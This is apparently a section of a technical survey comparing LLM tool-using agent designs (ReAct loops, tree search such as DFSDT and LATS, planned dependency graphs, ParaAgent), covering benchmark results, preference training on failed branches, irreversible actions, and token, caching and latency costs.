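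ToolChain* raised GPT-3.5's average success rate from 59.3% with ReAct to 68.5%, and GPT-4's from 69.6% to 74.7%, on four kinds of task, including home searches and trip bookings. The tasks come from a different dataset that is also called ToolBench. ToolChain* was also several times faster than Monte Carlo tree search and more successful, with the latter scoring 64.8% and 72.1%. ToolChain* had the advantage of a memory of successful plans, which grew during the evaluation. Removing either memory-based score lowered GPT-3.5's success rate by about three points.

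### Calls that can't be undone

All these methods can restore the model's context, since software only has to copy the earlier text back. But a call may also have changed something outside it. Write (c₀, w₀) for the context and the state of the world before a branch, and (c₁, w₁) for both after it. Backtracking gives

(c₀, w₁)

and not (c₀, w₀). The two are equivalent only if the branch changed nothing that matters, which is true of the soccer searches but not of many useful tools.

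Suppose a tree-search agent books a nonrefundable flight, finds that every hotel is full and abandons that branch. On the next branch, it books a flight to another city. The user has now paid for two flights, and if the agent went back to a point before the first booking, that booking may be missing from its context. A ReAct agent could make the same mistake, but it would still have the record it needed to cancel the first flight or tell the user.

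Zhou and colleagues name this as a limitation of LATS, but they argue that many environments, including WebShop and ToolBench, allow an agent to go back. WebShop allows this because it is simulated. In *ToolLLM*, the prompt included a warning that changes of state were irreversible, but the search software kept returning the model to earlier nodes.

Search systems can avoid this problem in several ways. SWE-Search, a system for fixing software bugs, stores each version of the code in a tree similar to a version-control history, according to *TreeFlex* (2026), so going back restores the files as well as the text. ToolChain* searches over plans before running them, so the search can't do damage. Its nodes contain the request and the earlier calls but no observations, so the search can't learn from results. For agents whose actions are irreversible, the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026)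 describes using the language model to simulate what each action would do. The simulation could be wrong, for example by showing hotel vacancies that don't exist.

Even harmless calls aren't always safe to repeat. Some services in ToolBench allow only five requests a month per account, so one search could use up the quota.

### Recognizing a bad branch

Search also depends on the model's ability to tell good branches from bad ones. Let p be the chance that a branch leads to a right answer, d the chance that the model abandons a wrong branch, and e the chance that it abandons a right one. If branches are independent and the search continues until the model accepts one, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

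p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − d)]

Suppose p = 40%. If the model never abandons a right branch, abandoning half of the wrong ones raises accuracy to 57%, and abandoning 90% of them raises it to 87%. If it abandons right and wrong branches equally often, accuracy stays at 40% however many branches it explores.

The model's ratings matter a great deal in LATS. Without them, its HotpotQA score fell from 63% to 37%, about the same as the best of 50 ReAct attempts. A version that used depth-first search instead of Monte Carlo tree search scored 42%. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, a depth-first version of Tree of Thoughts, which searches over written reasoning, did almost exactly as well as ReAct with both GPT models.

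A model can also give up on a branch and then try nearly the same thing again. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a film festival organizer's request for award-winning videos from Vimeo, people to invite as judges and a link to a YouTube video. The Vimeo tools were all down. A fine-tuned Llama model explored eight branches, each starting with the same Vimeo search, and gave up without trying the YouTube tool. DFSDT prompts the model to make a different call, but a call with slightly changed arguments counts as different.

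### Training on failed branches

Qin and colleagues trained ToolLLaMA only on the successful paths, while Chen and colleagues also used the failed branches. At each fork on a successful path, they paired the call that led to success with one the search had abandoned. In the soccer example, the context is the user's request, the preferred call is the search for "Rangers FC Glasgow" and the rejected call is the search for "Rangers".

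They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here x is the context, y⁺ the preferred call, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a copy of it saved before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the preferred call and less likely to write the rejected one, relative to the copy.

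Training can give a model the benefit of search while it follows a single path. The original search found the better call only after a failure and a prompt to try something else. The researchers removed that prompt from the training data, so the model learned to make the better call the first time. If this works for the soccer request, the agent goes straight from node 0 to node 4.

Preference training raised the average pass rate from 53% to 65% and cut the average number of steps from 32.1 to 22.6. A pass meant only that the agent gave a final answer without phrases such as "sorry". When GPT-3.5 judged the answers instead, the gain was seven points with one version and three with another. Chen and colleagues ran every model with DFSDT, so the results show that training shortened the tree search, but not that an agent could do without tree search.

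ToolLLaMA's scores suggest that imitating successful paths isn't enough. Under the original ToolEval rules, it passed 29.0% of tasks with ReAct and 66.7% with DFSDT, although the rules probably inflated the difference. Preference pairs give the model more information, but they can mark a sensible first call as rejected because the model made a mistake two steps later. Other pairs are clearer. In one, the agent already had a phone charger's details and reviews, so the preferred call requested current offers, while the rejected one fetched the details again.

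Reinforcement learning can also use trees. *TreeFlex* describes Tree-GRPO, a method that generates training attempts as a tree to identify more precisely which steps helped. When two attempts share their first three calls and only one succeeds, the difference must come from what happened after the third call. After training, the agent follows a single trajectory.

### Tree search and reasoning models

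The experiments on DFSDT, LATS and ToolChain* used models from 2023 and 2024 that had no training in reasoning between calls. A current reasoning model can compare several options in its thoughts before it makes a call, which uses no tool calls and changes nothing in the world. Some developers have encouraged this by training models on written records of searches, including dead ends. Such reasoning can replace some of what DFSDT does, but it can't show what an untried call would return.

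Within each of three studies, the stronger model gained less from search.

| Study and method | Weaker model's gain (points) | Stronger model's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *ToolLLM*, DFSDT | ChatGPT: 24.6 | GPT-4: 13.9 |
| *StableToolBench*, depth-first search | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 16.4 | GPT-4 Turbo: 7.5 |
| *ToolChain*, A* search | GPT-3.5: 9.2 | GPT-4: 5.1 |

If that pattern has continued, search would add little for current models on tasks like these. It could still help on harder tasks where first attempts often fail, particularly in software engineering. There, an agent can restore an earlier version of the code and run tests to check whether a branch worked.

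## The frameworks compared on the same tasks, with their costs

Most of the experiments so far compare two designs at a time, and they use different models, tasks and judges. In September 2026, *ParaAgent* compared a ReAct loop, depth-first search and parallel calling on the same tasks with the same three models. It also tested ReWOO, the one-step planner, with one of those models.

### Three designs, three models

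The main tasks were the 765 ToolBench requests from StableToolBench. The agents could search a library of 3,583 functions as they worked. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer completed the request, and a task counted as solved if either of two attempts passed. The table shows the average success rate in percent.

| Model | ReAct loop | Depth-first search | Parallel calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
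| Qwen3-32B | 41.0 | 45.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 47.7 | 29.3 |

Depth-first search added 16.8 points for the 4B model, 4.8 for the 32B model and nothing for GPT-4.1, which matches the pattern in the older search studies. With search, the 4B model did about as well as the 32B model. GPT-4.1's three scores are close together, and on API-Bank, a second benchmark, it solved 11 of 50 tasks with each design.

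The researchers attribute the Qwen models' poor results with parallel calling to calls sent without regard to dependencies. But none of the baselines averaged more than 1.1 actions per turn, so the parallel agents rarely made parallel calls. Something else, perhaps the prompt or the call format, probably caused much of Qwen3-32B's 9.4-point drop.

### Choosing the tools in advance

In a second condition, a search engine picked the tools before the agent started, and the agent couldn't look for others. The table shows GPT-4.1's average success in percent.

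| Design | Tools found during the task | Tools fixed beforehand | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 53.0 | 34.1 | 18.9 |
| Depth-first search | 52.3 | 33.9 | 18.4 |
| Parallel calling | 55.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| ReWOO | n/a | 37.0 | n/a |

Limiting agents to a fixed list of tools reduced performance far more than any choice among the designs improved it. An agent that gets an error from one weather service can look for another only if it can search for tools again. This is another benefit of reading results between calls, but few of the earlier comparisons measured it, because they gave every agent a fixed list.

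ReWOO's lead over ReAct depends on how the tasks are weighted. The averages give equal weight to three groups of tasks, although the hardest group has only 61 tasks, of which ReWOO solved 27 and ReAct 18. If every task counts equally, ReAct scores 38.0% and ReWOO 37.7%.

### A dependency graph inside a loop

ParaAgent is also the name of the researchers' own agent, a Qwen3-4B model trained to alternate between finding tools and using them. Suppose a user gives an address and asks for nearby restaurants and the local weather. The agent might take four turns:

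1. It lists the capabilities it needs and searches for all of them at once. Each search returns up to three tools.
2. It writes a plan that names the usable tools and their dependencies, then calls the tool that turns the address into coordinates.
3. It reads the coordinates and calls the restaurant and weather tools together, since both need the coordinates but neither needs the other.
4. It answers. If the weather tool had failed, it could have gone back to searching.

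The agent therefore plans a graph, as LLMCompiler does, but reads the results after each layer and can change the plan.

Its training began with imitation of 10,906 trajectories and continued with reinforcement learning. For each task, the model made eight attempts, and each attempt received separate rewards for its outcome, its plans and its format. The plan reward compared the declared dependencies with a graph of known dependencies among 50,011 tools. The researchers standardized each reward before adding them:

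A = z(outcome) + 0.5 z(plan) + 0.25 z(format)

where z is the same standardization as in GRPO. An attempt could earn the plan reward only if its answer was also good. When the researchers removed this condition, success in a single attempt fell from 49.7% to 40.6%, presumably because the model learned to write tidy plans that left out tools the task needed.

With two attempts per task, ParaAgent averaged 59.9%, the highest score in the study. The table compares ParaAgent with the best designs for GPT-4.1 and for its own base model.

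| Tasks | Number | GPT-4.1, parallel | Qwen3-4B, depth-first | ParaAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 474 | 62.9 | 47.5 | 58.4 |
| Several tools, same category | 230 | 57.8 | 53.0 | 65.7 |
| Several tools, same collection | 61 | 45.9 | 42.6 | 55.7 |
| Average of the three groups | | 55.5 | 47.7 | 59.9 |
| Every task counted equally | 765 | 60.0 | 48.8 | 60.4 |

In the last row, ParaAgent only ties with GPT-4.1, which is still impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters. Its lead over depth-first search with the same base model is large either way. ParaAgent also averaged 3.74 turns per task across the two benchmarks, compared with 19.5 for that search.

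It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the design. The untrained base model solved 22.1% of the ToolBench tasks in one attempt. Imitation learning raised this to 31.9%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 49.7%. The training data included thousands of other ToolBench tasks, and GPT-4.1 and the ordinary Qwen models did not have this training. The study has no ReAct agent trained on the same data as a control.

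Other limits apply to all the scores. StableToolBench relies heavily on stored and simulated responses. GPT-4.1 judged its own answers as well as the other models', and the researchers checked only the judge they used in training, not GPT-4.1, against human labels. They also ran the competing designs themselves, with Qwen3's thinking mode turned off. Allowing two attempts favors agents whose results vary, because a second attempt is more likely to pass if it doesn't repeat the first one's failure.

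### Search against repeated ReAct runs

Besides the fixed plans and replanning agents described earlier, Oota and colleagues tested a search agent. The agent wrote up to four competing plans (3.35 on average) and ran each from a fresh copy of the environment. A model judge then picked the best trajectory without access to the success results. This is closer to several complete attempts than to DFSDT's backtracking. As a control, the researchers ran the plain ReAct loop three times and used the same judge to choose a trajectory. The table shows success rates in percent.

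| Benchmark | Model | ReAct, one run | ReAct, judge picks from three | ReAct, any of three succeeds | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
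| | Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| | Qwen3.6-35B | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 5.2 |

In the household game ALFWorld and on WebArena, search beat the judged ReAct runs by 13 to 39 points, so extra attempts alone don't explain its success. In ALFWorld, it also beat a perfect choice among the three ReAct runs. Repeated runs of one loop probably made the same mistakes, as in the DFSDT experiments. On software bugs, search did no better than repeated ReAct runs. A hierarchical design, which splits a task into subgoals and gives each to a separate worker, did best there, solving 44.2% of the bugs with DeepSeek and 33.0% with Qwen.

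The ALFWorld gap probably overstates the value of search. DeepSeek's 44% with ReAct is lower than the 57% that PaLM averaged in 2022, perhaps because the DeepSeek agent had a limit of 24 steps and no worked examples. The search agent also started each plan from a fresh copy of the environment, which real tasks rarely allow.

Oota and colleagues then asked the models to choose a design for each task, but the models' choices did no better than the same mix of designs assigned at random. Even perfect choices would help less than they seem to. With DeepSeek in ALFWorld, 95.3% of tasks were solved by at least one of the four planning designs, but three attempts with search alone solved 97.8%.

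*TreeFlex* stores each intermediate state in a tree with a short summary, and the model reads the summaries to decide which state to resume. After reinforcement learning, a 4B model scored 48.8% on hard research questions, compared with 41.5% for a ReAct loop. Both had the same limit on context length, but that doesn't limit how many tokens they use in total.

### A planned graph in a simulated company

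*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee, 2026) compared a system that planned a dependency graph and could replan with a ReAct loop that could make parallel calls. The tools were up to 200 simulated specialist agents for jobs such as finance and maintenance. The table shows the percentage of the expected answer that each system gave in the smallest and largest settings.

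| Type of request | Under 10 agents, graph | Under 10 agents, ReAct | 200 agents, graph | 200 agents, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 91 | 96 | 36 | 54 |
| Independent calls | 95 | 92 | 52 | 52 |
| Dependent and independent calls | 87 | 74 | 73 | 82 |
| Incomplete first response | 94 | 98 | 32 | 59 |

With 20 to 80 agents, the graph did better than ReAct on all four types of request. With 200, ReAct did better on three and tied on the fourth. The largest gap was on requests where a specialist agent's first reply was incomplete. In one, the system queried whether a machine could run for two weeks and received only the machine's current condition, so it had to detect that the forecast was missing and send a second query.

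The researchers suggest the graph system did worse because each replan could repeat an unreliable search for the right agents. This would fit *ParaAgent*'s finding that access to the right tools matters more than the design. But the largest setting had only 50 scenarios, and the margins of error on those incomplete replies were 27 to 30 points. The requests also differed between settings, so the results don't show that the number of agents caused the reversal.

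### Counting input tokens

These studies rarely report costs in a comparable form, but much of the cost follows from how often the model rereads its context. Let P be the length of the prompt, including the tool descriptions, C the number of calls, and a the number of tokens that each call adds (its thought, arguments and observation). If the model runs T times and spreads its calls evenly, it reads an average of P + aC/2 tokens per run, for a total of

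input = T (P + aC/2)

In an ordinary loop, T = C + 1, because the model runs once for each call and once for the answer. A planner and a solver need two runs regardless of the number of calls. With a 3,000-token prompt and seven calls that each add 500 tokens, the loop reads an average of 4,750 tokens on each of its eight turns, or 38,000 in total. A planner and a solver read about 9,500, and an agent that makes the calls in three batches reads about 19,000.

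Longer tasks widen the gap. With 15 calls, the loop reads 108,000 tokens and the planner and solver read 13,500, so the ratio rises from four to eight. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) argues that much of this rereading is wasted when results change only the next call's arguments, not the strategy.

Measured savings, such as the two- to threefold saving reported by Otani and colleagues, are smaller than the formula suggests because real planners sometimes replan. Planning can even use more tokens if a ReAct loop still carries out the plan. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), an agent that planned, checked its plan and then worked through airline and retail tasks used 7 to 27% more tokens than plain ReAct, depending on the model.

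### Prompt caching

Providers store the results of processing recent text and charge less for that text if the next request begins with exactly the same words. *Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens and $0.175 per million cached ones. A loop suits this pricing well because each turn repeats the previous context and adds a little at the end.

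In the example, only 6,500 of the loop's 38,000 tokens are new when the model reads them. If the rest are priced at a tenth of the full rate, the loop costs as much as 9,650 full-price tokens.

| Design | Model runs | Input tokens | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, one call per turn | 8 | 38,000 | 9,650 |
| Loop, three batches | 4 | 19,000 | 7,750 |
| Planner and solver | 2 | 9,500 | 6,800 |

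The planner's advantage shrinks from a factor of four to 1.4, and it disappears if the solver has a different prompt and can't reuse the planner's cache. Output also becomes a larger part of the bill. GPT-5.2's output cost $14 per million tokens, 80 times the price of cached input, so writing long thoughts in a loop may cost more than rereading everything else.

Lumer and colleagues measured the savings from caching with research agents that had 10,000-token system prompts. Caching cut costs by 79 to 81% for GPT-5.2, 78 to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46 to 48% for GPT-4o and 28 to 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on which parts of the context they cached. Most of the saving came from the system prompt, so the savings might differ for an agent with a short prompt and long observations.

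Small details can prevent these savings. A timestamp at the start of the prompt changes the opening text, so nothing after it matches the cache. Summarizing or deleting old calls has the same effect from the point of the change onward. Caching also requires a minimum prompt length, which was 1,024 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and 4,096 for Gemini, so the first three turns of the example loop would be too short for Gemini to cache.

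Finding tools during a task can also break the cache if software adds each new tool to a list at the start of the prompt. ParaAgent avoids this by returning new tool descriptions as later messages, which leaves the earlier text unchanged.

### Waiting for the model and the tools

Caching saves less time than money, because the model still has to generate its output on every run. Lumer and colleagues found that, with the best settings for each model, caching cut the wait for the first token by 6 to 31%.

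If a model run takes g seconds and a tool takes ℓ seconds, a loop with C calls takes

(C + 1) g + Cℓ

The total time for a planned graph is the planner's time plus the solver's time plus Dℓ, where D is again the length of the longest chain of dependent calls. Suppose a run takes 4 seconds, a planner takes 10 seconds to write seven calls at once, and the longest chain has three calls.

| Tool time | Loop | Graph, longest chain 3 | Graph, longest chain 7 |
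|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 39 s | 17 s | 21 s |
| 30 seconds | 242 s | 104 s | 224 s |

With fast tools, the graph saves time mainly by running the model less often, so it helps even when every call depends on the previous one. With slow tools, it saves much time only if calls can run in parallel.

*KAIJU* (2026) reports times for a planned graph and a ReAct loop in one system. Targeted queries took 6.3 seconds with the graph and 11.3 with ReAct, complex ones took 9.5 and 28.9, and computational ones took 25.2 and 43.7. Part of the difference arises because the graph system used the smaller GPT-4.1-mini for the stages after execution, while the ReAct loop used GPT-4.1 throughout. ReAct used the larger model throughout because each of its turns mixes reasoning with choosing a call.

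Planned graphs aren't always faster. In the simulated company, with 200 agents and no way to interrupt a running task, urgent requests waited behind other work for an average of 305 seconds in the graph system and 107 seconds in the ReAct system. Dhanyamraju and colleagues didn't isolate the cause, but their graph system ran extra model checks after each reply and sometimes replanned.

### What a tree costs

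A full tree search is by far the most expensive design. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, puts the token cost of Tree of Thoughts at about bᵈ times that of a simple prompt, where b is the number of options at each node and d is the depth. Tool calls also lengthen the context at every level. If generating each node takes one model run, the input is

Σⱼ bʲ (P + (j − 1)a), for j from 1 to d

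With three options at each of four levels and the same prompt as before, this comes to 513,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 for a single path of four calls.

Practical methods avoid most of this by stopping early. DFSDT, for example, used less than three times as many tokens as ReAct. Caching should also help, because the provider may still have the earlier text stored when an agent returns to a previous node, although some providers keep it for only five minutes.

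A design that uses little compute per attempt can use more per completed task than a heavier design that succeeds, if it usually fails. In *ParaAgent*, depth-first search with Qwen3-4B averaged 19.5 turns per task and completed 25.7% of tasks across the two benchmarks, which works out to about 76 turns per completed task. The trained agent needed about 10 turns per completed task.
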